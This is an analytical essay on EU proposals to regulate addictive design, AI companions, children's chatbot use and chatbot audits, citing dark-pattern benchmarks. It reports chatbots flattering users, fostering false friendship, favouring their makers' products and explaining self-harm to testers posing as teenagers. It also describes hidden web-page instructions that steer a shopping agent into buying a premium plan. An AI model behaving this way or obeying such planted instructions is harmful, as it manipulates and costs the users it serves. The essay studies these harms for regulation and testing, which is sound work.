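Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions". An AI companion's simulated relationship is the obvious example of such an interaction. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) adds misleading push notifications. Companies could keep all these features but would have to let users switch them off.

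The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It rejected this option partly because it feared disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Virkkunen accepted that addictive design can harm adults too but said many adults like such features, for example streaks that encourage them to exercise or learn a language. She wants a "very visible" switch so that users can choose.

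Her argument supports giving people a choice, but it doesn't show which setting should be the default, since an adult who likes streaks could turn them on if they were off. Raising the concern about business models is more candid, because turning the features off by default would cost a company a lot only if many users wouldn't bother to turn them on. Some of those users would have enjoyed the features, so they would lose out under the stronger rule too.

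In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in. This figure excludes respondents who opposed EU action, and people who answer consultations are rarely typical of the public. Still, the Commission chose a weaker rule than most of these supporters wanted.

The default could greatly affect revenue. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that addictive features earn a platform €200 million a year in the EU, and that this revenue falls in proportion to the number of users who have them switched off. The shares in the table are invented.

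| Rule | Users with the features on | Yearly revenue from the features |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | €200 million |
| Off switch, which 5% of users use | 95% | €190 million |
| Off switch, which 20% use | 80% | €160 million |
| Off by default, and 60% turn them on | 60% | €120 million |
| Off by default, and 25% turn them on | 25% | €50 million |

A company won't build a feature if developing and testing it costs more than the revenue it brings in. In this example, a feature that costs €100 million a year would still be worth building with an off switch, but not if it were off by default and only a quarter of users turned it on. The loss from an off switch may be smaller than in the table, because the most compulsive users bring in the most revenue and may be the least likely to switch the features off.

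Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, objects that the act leaves people to protect themselves against practices that companies design, test and profit from. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules. Two members of the European Parliament share her doubts. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, wants the features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens, predicts another "stupid cookie banner" and says technology companies had asked for exactly this approach.

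Cookie banners appear because the law requires companies to obtain consent first, which is the opt-in approach the critics prefer, so the comparison with cookies supports their case less than it seems to. A rule that kept addictive features off by default would give companies a reason to keep asking users to turn them on. The ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision would limit this, as would Article 29, which forbids any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. Parliament would need to keep both provisions if it chose the stronger default.

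### What the switch would turn off in a chatbot

A video app can disable autoplay without changing its videos, but a chatbot's warmth, flattery and useful answers may all come from the same model. A company could comply by letting users choose a more formal personality, as OpenAI did after users complained about GPT-5. But in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, endorsing replies influenced people just as much when the tone was neutral, so a switch that removed only the affectionate language would leave that influence intact.

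Users also have to want to use the switch, and those who enjoy a chatbot's flattery have little reason to look for it. Article 17 is therefore better suited to addressing compulsive use, which people often notice and resent, than manipulation they enjoy.

Companies could also misuse the switch as a legal defence, answering every complaint about a manipulative companion by saying that users can change the settings. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature covered by Article 17 could still be unlawful under Article 10 or the general ban on unfair practices if users can turn it off. She wants the text to say that it can.

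### Industry's case against a new law

DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, opposed a new act a year before the proposal. Its *Digital fairness* (2025) argued that such an act would duplicate existing rules, which rest on broad principles so that they can adapt to new practices, and that authorities should enforce those rules instead. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but she concludes that new rules are needed because the practices spread anyway while regulators had to prove unfairness case by case.

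The trade association's argument is stronger for false claims and hidden cancellation buttons than for addictive features, which it says existing law addresses "explicitly". *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), written two months earlier by the law firm Osborne Clarke, noted that "addictive designs" had no official legal definition and were not named in any European law, even in a preamble. A company could reasonably say that it did not know where the limit was. The new act would weaken that excuse, although Article 17 would also confirm that companies may offer the features as long as they provide a switch.

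### Personalised advertising

Article 12 would forbid companies to target ads through profiling when they know "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. For adults, it would forbid targeting based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. The Digital Services Act already contains similar bans for online platforms. Article 12 would also cover ChatGPT, which probably falls outside those bans because it is classified as a search engine.

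If a user tells ChatGPT that she has depression, OpenAI could not use this to build a profile and show her ads for sleeping aids. But if she says that her husband has moved out, that is not obviously sensitive data in the legal sense. A company might also claim that matching an ad only to the current message is not profiling. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 leaves out a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment had favoured.

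A Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a "lawful business model". The act would therefore make some personal information less valuable to advertisers, but an ad-funded chatbot would still earn more from longer conversations. Goutbeek's proposed restriction on advertising would go much further. The ban on profiling minors also has a weakness, because companies don't have to process additional data to find out a user's age. A company that avoids looking for signs of age is less likely to reach "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor.

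Article 14 of the Digital Fairness Act would affect companion apps that sell virtual gifts. It would make companies show the real price of anything they sell for a virtual currency that users buy. For minors, it would keep such currencies off by default until a parent approves them. The Commission thus accepts the stronger default for children's spending, although it rejected that default for the time adults spend on a service.

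### AI agents that act for consumers

The proposal also contains rules on AI agents, programs that act on a consumer's behalf, for example by comparing flights and buying a ticket. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks these rules deserve a separate analysis. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the rules would give consumers a high level of protection.

Agents make biased recommendations harder to notice. When a chatbot recommends an overpriced sponsored flight, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the user can still ask to compare prices before buying. An agent that buys the ticket without asking removes that opportunity. If the company behind the agent earns a commission and hides it, that would fall under the ban on misleading omissions that the act carries over from the old directive. Proving it would depend on records of the offers the agent considered and the payments the company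 received.

Sellers could also try to manipulate the agent. A web page might contain hidden instructions for the agent to choose the premium plan. The consumer never sees the instructions but pays for the plan, so the page distorts her economic behaviour even though it deceives only her software. Article 10 should cover this, but the usual legal test of how an average consumer would react makes little sense when a program reads the page.

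A loyal agent could make some manipulation unprofitable, because it would ignore a bright upgrade button and a companion's guilt-inducing plea not to cancel. A company that relies on such tactics would then have a reason to block agents or require a human to cancel in person, so a right to cancel through an agent would usefully complement the bans.

### Fines and enforcement

In serious cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the main reason for replacing the directive, because the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly. The Commission's new powers also depend on a separate regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, which it proposed at the same time.

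For the platform in the example, the Commission could impose a fine of up to €600 million, while the ceiling for coordinated national fines could stay as low as €80 million. An off switch that 5% of people use would cost the platform €10 million a year, so the larger fine gives it a strong reason to obey Article 17. But a high fine only secures compliance with the duty in the law, and Article 17's duty is modest. Once the company has provided the switch, it can lawfully keep the other €190 million.

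Breaking any duty in the new chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice. A regulator would not have to prove that a missing off switch changed anyone's behaviour, as it must under the general clause, so cases about the specific duties should be quicker. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for a law that requires so many companies to redesign their interfaces.

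### Emotional dependency under the KIDS Act

The Commission chose stronger rules for minors. According to Ströbele Romero, the KIDS Act would ban addictive features for children, while adults could only switch them off. Its Article 14 deals specifically with chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that companies would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

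This duty concerns the probable effect on the child, so a company could not defend itself by saying it never intended to make her dependent. The duty is also not limited to particular tactics, so rewording a goodbye message would not help if the new version had the same effect. Oregon's and Washington's lists are easier to apply to a single message, but Article 14 is better suited to harm that builds up over months of messages that each look harmless.

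The article applies to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. It would cover ChatGPT and Replika if they meet those definitions and minors can use them, whatever audience they advertise to. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock similarly warns that the act as a whole could impose new obligations on companies whose services are not aimed at children.

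Companies would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although the smallest firms would be exempt from monitoring. That exemption is hard to justify for companion apps, because a firm with few employees can have many users. If a chatbot is part of a social network, video service or game, the company would not be allowed to activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

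The KIDS Act would generally bar children under 13 from holding accounts on certain social media and video services, and let those aged 13 and 14 have limited accounts under a parent's supervision. It sets no such minimum age for chatbots, which younger children could use through parental controls. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) questions this difference, using a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI every week, compared with 26% according to parents. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to help their children with it.

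Parental control cannot work well if parents don't know that their children use the product. Galissaire thinks companies should remain mainly responsible. Her survey gives some reason to worry about companions in particular. Of the teenagers who used them, 59% said they spent more time on them than they wanted, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. She warns that this is not evidence of addiction. Regular users of companions were more likely to report negative emotions every week, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek a companion.

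### When attachment becomes dependency

Virkkunen said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). But Article 14 does not ban emotional engagement, as Roeingh points out, and comforting a lonely teenager may be what makes a companion chatbot useful. Companies would therefore have to predict when comfort will become dependency.

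Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and promises it will always be there. No single message looks harmful, but over weeks she may come to rely on it instead of other people. He sees a grey area where regular use turns into reliance, for example when the chatbot acts upset as the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls her away from human relationships. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

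Based on his examples, a regulator could start by treating a chatbot's expressions of distress at goodbye and claims to be irreplaceable as strong evidence against the company, because a chatbot can comfort a child without either. Warmth and constant availability are harder to judge. For those, the company would need to know whether children who use the product see their friends less or find it harder to stop, and whether a less affectionate version would have helped them as much.

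A test before release will often be too short to answer this. The trial by Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks of regular conversations to show how people's reactions to a warm chatbot changed, and the participants were adults. Few parents would volunteer a child for a trial testing whether a chatbot makes children dependent. Most of the evidence will have to come from monitoring after release, when the company is already earning money from the product.

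Roeingh's other main criticism is that Article 14 does not expressly address training. A chatbot may seem like a friend because training rewarded empathy and agreement, even if nobody instructed it to act like one. In principle, Article 14's reference to "system behaviors" covers this behaviour however it arose. But a company could train its model to bring users back, test it briefly for dependency and report finding none.

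Article 14 would address this better if it required the risk assessment to include records of training rewards and rejected versions. A regulator would need the same records to enforce China's clause on service goals. They could show whether the company had rejected a version that served children equally well because children returned to it less often. The expected cost of a fine would then influence which model the company chose as well as how that model worded its replies.

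### A chatbot that forgets

Article 14 would also prevent companions and general chatbots, by default, from using what a minor told them, or what they inferred about the minor, in later conversations. The preamble says that lasting memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. A companion that remembers a user's favourite song and last week's argument also seems to know the user, which makes it harder to leave.

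Turning off companions' memory by default may reduce lock-in more than any other provision in the two proposals. A teenager who has told one companion a lot about her life would lose that history if she switched to another, but if neither remembers her by default, she loses little by leaving. The rule could also reduce sales of longer memory, which a companion can easily advertise as a way to save the friendship. Its effect depends largely on who may change the default, because a company that can ask a 13-year-old for permission will usually get it.

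A chatbot's memory can also protect a child. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and says the next day that she is tired. A chatbot with no record of the earlier conversation might treat this as an ordinary complaint. Article 14 therefore allows a system to reuse earlier information when necessary for safety.

To use the exception, a company would have to examine every conversation and keep at least some of the information, because it can't know in advance which conversations will matter for safety. If it then gave the whole history to the model that writes the replies, the exception would defeat the rule's purpose. The company could instead keep a separate record of warnings and pass on only what the model needs to respond safely, such as the user's mention of suicide the day before. A regulator could check how often the company used the exception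 and whether the companion also used those memories to seem closer to the child.

A general-purpose chatbot is less useful if it forgets past conversations. A pupil who told it on Monday that she finds fractions difficult would have to explain this again on Tuesday, even though remembering it would be unlikely to make her emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Parliament could allow memory for schoolwork, but children confide in the same chatbot that helps with their homework, so the company would have to separate the two kinds of information reliably.

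The rule also applies to later conversations but does not clearly apply to training. A company could learn from thousands of minors' chats that a certain kind of reply brings them back, then train its model to give such replies without retaining information about any individual child. A narrow reading of the rule might allow this.

### Legal categories and business models

Fernandes and Palumbo see both proposals as a legal milestone because "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. Operative provisions can create duties, while a preamble mainly helps courts interpret them. But the category has very different consequences in the two acts. For example, companies would be barred from using streaks on children but could leave them on for adults until they turn them off.

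Sibony and colleagues credit the proposed Digital Fairness Act with turning many valuable ideas into legal language, but question its scope, its coherence and whether it can protect people effectively. They welcome Article 5(3), which recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances and not only their age or disability. But the circumstances must be grave enough to impair a person's judgement, so the article might cover bereavement but not ordinary loneliness. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that loneliness, exhaustion or money worries can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such weaknesses from people's behaviour.

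In May, before either proposal, Albert and colleagues argued that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models", and that companies' advantages in power and information make the problem worse. They also found the scope and enforcement of the Digital Services Act insufficient. Article 10 and the Commission's new powers would address part of this criticism. The proposed act would let regulators examine how a company keeps people online, but it would not change what the company earns from doing so.

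In February, EDRi had asked for a separate regulation on "structural fairness", supported by amendments to the existing directives. The Commission instead turned the main directive into a regulation and added specific duties. This gives companies clearer rules, but most of the duties apply to particular practices, not the business model behind them.

Parliament could make the default in Article 17 depend on how a company earns its revenue. Addictive features would be off by default wherever more use directly earns the company more money, as it does with advertising. A language course with a flat fee could keep its streaks on, while an ad-funded companion app would have to ask users before turning them on. A company that charges a flat fee could still profit from subscribers who stay because they are attached to its product, so Parliament would need a separate rule for features that make it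 harder to cancel.

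## Independent testing and audits

Most of these laws work only if regulators and courts know how a chatbot behaves and why, and the company holds nearly all of that evidence. Goutbeek proposes a public body that would test AI companions and publish comparative ratings, as Euro NCAP has done for new cars since 1997. The body could not fine anyone, but companies with bad results would lose customers, and regulators could use the findings in their own cases.

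### How crash ratings changed the car market

In the mid-1990s European law required only one full-scale crash test, which checked how far the steering column intruded in a frontal impact. Nobody published the results, so a carmaker that paid for a stronger body had little evidence of it to show buyers.

On 4 February 1997 Euro NCAP released its first ratings, for seven small cars. Two earned three stars out of a possible four, four earned two, and the Rover 100 earned one. According to evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, sales of the Rover collapsed and the company withdrew it six months later. The two-star cars stayed on the market, but the Rover was vulnerable because its design dated from 1980.

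Carmakers protested that no car could earn four stars in Euro NCAP's crash tests, but Volvo's S40 did so five months later, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Manufacturers were soon paying for tests of their own cars, according to *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016), a history by people from Euro NCAP and organisations that work with it. The ratings also gave companies a reason to do more than the law required, because a car that merely meets the legal standard gets no stars, according to the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV.

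Goutbeek cites research in which five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. The 23% is actually the difference in the risk of serious or fatal injury, and the difference for all injuries was 10%. In *Developments in car crash safety*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analysed more than 200,000 Swedish two-car crashes and found a similar difference of 22% for serious or fatal injuries.

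These studies show that the tests measure something real. They don't show that publishing the results made cars safer, because European law introduced its own tougher crash tests in 1998, which may also have improved safety. Euro NCAP's claim to have helped save 78,000 lives has the same weakness, since it rests on an estimate of car-occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015, when those legal tests also applied.

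Pedestrian protection is a less encouraging precedent. Car buyers care less about the safety of the people they might hit than about their own. Van Ratingen and colleagues describe an industry unwilling to pay for safer car fronts, and pedestrian scores rose markedly only after 2009, when Euro NCAP made pedestrian safety part of a single overall rating and the EU introduced a new regulation.

The effect of ratings depends on what buyers want, and some users want a chatbot that flatters them. These users might choose a chatbot because it scored badly for sycophancy. Ratings should have more effect on parents and schools, who choose a chatbot for someone else.

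### Where chatbots differ from cars

Chatbots are harder to test under standard conditions than cars in a crash laboratory, because a chatbot's behaviour depends on who is talking to it and for how long. Goutbeek describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT explained how to self-harm within two minutes, but wrote a detailed suicide plan only after 65 minutes, so a half-hour test would have missed the plan.

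Random sampling can also miss the users most at risk. In the training experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful wishes in the 2% of simulated users who would reward it for doing so. A tester who sampled 100 users at random would have a 13% chance of missing this group entirely. If the model did this in only a tenth of its conversations with such users, the tester would need about 1,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

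A chatbot's safety may also vary between the EU's 24 official languages, because companies train their models mostly on English. Euro NCAP faced a similar problem when carmakers sold less well-equipped versions of their cars in central and eastern Europe. In 2007 it began to require that the safety equipment it tested come as standard, and by 2012 it required this throughout the EU. A chatbot's rating could likewise depend on the language in which it is least safe.

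Chatbots change faster than cars. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety, published results about twice a year, while OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update and began withdrawing it within four days. A chatbot rating would have to specify the version it covers and expire when the company makes a significant change.

The most serious difference is that nobody keeps the equivalent of crash records for chatbots. Kullgren and colleagues could compare car star ratings with police reports and hospital data. No public database counts the friendships people gave up or the evenings they wish they had spent differently, so a rating body could not easily check whether users of a five-star chatbot were better off.

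### What to test for

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, offers a starting list of 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots, drawn from hundreds of existing taxonomies and grouped into five areas. The table gives one of the report's examples from each area and suggests where an examiner would look for evidence.

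| Area | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | Meta AI promises to keep a user's secret, though the company can use the chat | Conversations; rules on staff access |
| Misleading information | Replika presents itself as "a companion that truly cares" | Advertising and sign-up screens |
| Engagement | ChatGPT's break reminder has a large black button for "keep chatting" and a faint way out | Screens; A/B tests of the design |
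| False emotional connection | A companion implies that a departing user is neglecting it | Long conversations |
| Coercive selling | Replika sends a blurred "romantic selfie" that only subscribers can see | Conversations; revenue records |

The list shows what could go wrong but doesn't show how often it happens. Joshi and colleagues found no evidence, for example, that companies time advertisements to moments when users are vulnerable. Some of their examples look harmless. They count it as a dark pattern when ChatGPT asks for a room's dimensions after a question about furniture, although the answer would improve the advice.

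Joshi and colleagues accept that many of the patterns do harm mainly in combination, or are acceptable with safeguards, so a body that simply counted patterns would penalise useful chatbots. They would rule out others completely, including playing on users' emotions and sneaking purchases past them. A rating could treat those as automatic failures, so that a chatbot that begs users to stay could not make up the lost points with good privacy settings. Car ratings have had this problem. Euro NCAP's *MG 3 receives four stars* reports that the car kept its four stars even though a critical part of a seat failed in the crash test.

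### DarkBench

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for dark patterns in language models. It has 660 prompts meant to provoke six of these patterns, some written by the researchers and the rest generated by language models. Fourteen models answered each prompt once. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then judged whether each answer contained the pattern its prompt was meant to provoke.

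| Pattern | What counts | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52%, 94% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% | 41%, 97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or misleading content | 55% | 15%, 86% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 1%, 76% |
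| Brand bias | Favouring its maker's products | 29% | 1%, 64% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's beliefs dishonestly | 13% | 1%, 32% |

On average, 48% of the test conversations contained a dark pattern. The prompts were designed to provoke dark patterns, so this figure can't be used to estimate how common they are in ordinary conversations. The differences between models are more informative, because every model was given the same prompts.

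Some of DarkBench's labels imply more than the test measures. "User retention" counts friendly-sounding replies, but nobody measured whether those replies kept users talking. "Harmful generation" is a different danger, because a model that writes misinformation on request isn't manipulating the person who asked for it. Sycophancy was the rarest pattern in DarkBench, which looked for dishonesty, but Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements and found that models endorsed users' conduct far more often than people did.

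The test also uses one prompt at a time and leaves out most of what makes a chatbot a product, including memory, notifications and the private instructions companies give their chatbots. All fourteen models predate 2025, so the scores no longer reflect the models people use.

Kran and colleagues suggest that developers train their models on DarkBench to remove the dark patterns it tests for. That might help with these prompts, but it would ruin the benchmark as an independent test. Carmakers did something similar with crash tests. The dummies' knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard, so carmakers removed hazards from those areas but often left them in other places that real people's knees hit. Euro NCAP responded by inspecting the whole dashboard. A chatbot tester would need to keep its prompts secret and replace them regularly.

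### Newer tests

Several tests from 2026 use longer conversations. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the user asks a question and then keeps pushing for a particular answer. A language model acting as judge records which answer the chatbot supports at first and which it supports later, and the researchers use those records to calculate how often the chatbot yields. The results depend less on the judge's discretion because it doesn't have to decide whether a reply is sycophantic.

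*FIGS* (2026) tests chatbots for sycophancy in 390 scenarios and for "calibrated validation" in 110, and scores the two separately to avoid penalizing kindness. The sycophancy score reflects the chatbot's worst reply, so later caveats cannot cancel out an earlier bad answer. This makes sense because a user may act on the bad answer before reading the caveat.

Model judges make this testing affordable, but they also introduce errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the *FIGS* judge agreed with human labels on sycophancy at 0.75 in one set of conversations and 0.63 in another. People agreed with one another at only 0.60 on the first set, so some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the concept. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), two model judges disagreed on at least one label in about a fifth of cases.

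In *Pander Score* (2026), one judge scored every model 6 to 34 points higher than another judge did on one of the paper's two measures. This is a problem for writing a score into law, because if the legal limit were 40, a model that scored 30 with one judge might fail with the other. The ranking of the models stayed stable, however, so comparative ratings are more reliable than a legal pass mark.

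Human raters can help check AI systems. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) first had people rate chatbots with a questionnaire, then had models apply its eight questions to 838 human-chatbot conversations averaging ten exchanges each.

Tests can also measure whether manipulation works. *AI Watchdog* (2026) planted five dark patterns in conversations with real participants and followed each with a choice, to see whether people chose what the chatbot had steered them toward. A rating body could use this method to decide which patterns deserve the heaviest penalties, but not to find out how often commercial chatbots use them.

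*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what Goutbeek wants. Experts helped choose its measures, which cover good behaviour as well as bad, and its simulated users include teenagers and adults. Despite its name, the benchmark measures what the chatbot says, not what happens to people afterwards. Its conversations have six turns, too few to show how a chatbot behaves after an hour or a month.

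### What only the company's records can show

Two companies' chatbots may flatter users equally often, even though only one of the companies knowingly rejected a more honest version. Testers could not detect this difference from conversations with the chatbots, but auditors could if they examined each company's targets, A/B tests, staff bonuses and revenue from each feature.

Kran and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of its answers to the relevant prompts. That bias might be deliberate, or the model might have picked it up from its training data, so the test does not establish their claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products.

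Article 37 of the Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to the relevant data and premises. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, including those on systemic risk, and the company publishes their report without the confidential parts. The act doesn't require auditors to examine bonuses or rejected versions, although they could ask for them as evidence about risk.

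Article 40 also lets outside researchers apply through a national regulator for a company's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The Commission can also require a company to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms, the power best suited to finding engagement optimisation.

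The audits of ChatGPT have not yet begun, and their value will depend on whether they cover ordinary conversation as well as search. Most companion apps have far too few European users to qualify for such audits.

Neither California's SB 243 nor the new Oregon and Washington laws require an outside audit, even of the crisis referrals that companies must report.

Goutbeek would also ban companies from obstructing independent safety tests. Researchers can currently test many chatbots through ordinary commercial access, but a company can change its terms or block their accounts. The ban would protect tests of a chatbot's behaviour but would not give researchers access to the company's files.

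### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it, as credit-rating agencies did before the financial crisis. Suppose an auditor earns €500,000 a year from a company and hopes to keep the contract for six more years. If a critical report carries a 50% risk of losing the contract, it costs the auditor €1.5 million on average. If outsiders would discover a softened report only one time in ten, the penalty for softening it would have to exceed €15 million to deter the auditor.

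The Digital Services Act reduces auditors' conflicts of interest but doesn't remove them, because the company being audited still chooses its auditor. Auditors may not accept fees that depend on the result, sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

Euro NCAP's car safety tests show that an industry can fund testing without deciding the results. Carmakers pay for many of the tests, but an organisation of governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers sets the rules. A regulator could similarly charge chatbot companies a fixed fee, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat some of the work. Auditors would then lose nothing by writing a critical report.

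Goutbeek suggests three options for who could run his rating body: the EU's AI Office (which he says already lacks resources), a new non-profit, or a group of member states that starts testing without waiting for the others. Britain's transport department started Euro NCAP's first tests in much the same way. The cost need not be prohibitive. Euro NCAP spent about €160 million on testing in its first 20 years, or €8 million a year, not counting the cars.

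### An audit that could detect engagement optimisation

The auditor would need several kinds of record, and most of them contain no conversations.

| Record | What it could show | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Team targets and bonus rules | Whether staff earn more when users return more often | Staff only |
| Training rewards and their weights | Whether training favours longer conversations | None |
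| A/B results for all versions, including rejected ones | What the company gave up to gain retention | Totals only |
| Release decisions and testers' objections | What managers knew | Staff only |
| Revenue by feature and level of use | Whether the heaviest users bring in the most money | Totals only |
| Log of every version that users received | Whether the company left out any tests | None |

The auditor would choose which releases in the log to examine, so that the company could not offer only its best examples. For each release, the auditor would compare the winning version with the rejected ones on retention and benefit to users.

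Suppose a company chose between two versions of its product 40 times in a year, after measuring retention and user benefit for each version. In 28 of those choices, the same version won on both measures, so they don't show which measure the company prioritizes. In the other 12, the measures conflicted, and the company chose the version with higher retention 11 times. If it had been equally likely to choose either version, it would have favored retention 11 or more times with a probability of about 0.3%. This is strong evidence of a preference for retention, but not proof of manipulation. The differences in benefit may have been tiny, or the chosen versions may have been faster or cheaper to run. The auditor would have to read the reasons managers gave at the time.

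A company could defeat this method by never measuring benefit to users, so the rules would have to require that measurement in every major A/B test. Because instant ratings can reward flattery, the company should ask users some weeks later whether the time was well spent and whether they had tried to cut down their use.

The auditor should also test the rejected versions, so companies would have to keep them for a year or so. Simulated users, some posing as lonely people or teenagers, could hold long conversations with the released and rejected versions in several languages. If the released version discourages users from saying goodbye and the rejected one doesn't, the auditor can consider that difference alongside the retention figures.

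Testing with simulated users doesn't expose anyone's private data, but at some point the auditor has to check that they resemble real users. The auditor can do much of this without reading anyone's messages. It can send its analysis program to the company's servers and take away only totals for groups of, for example, at least 100 users, so that no figure describes one person.

Users could also volunteer their conversations. Removing names would not be enough to protect privacy, because details of a divorce, for example, can identify both spouses, including the one who never agreed to take part. Auditors should therefore read these conversations only on a secure system, without keeping copies. Volunteers may differ from other users, so auditors would have to compare their patterns of use with the company-wide totals before drawing conclusions from their conversations.
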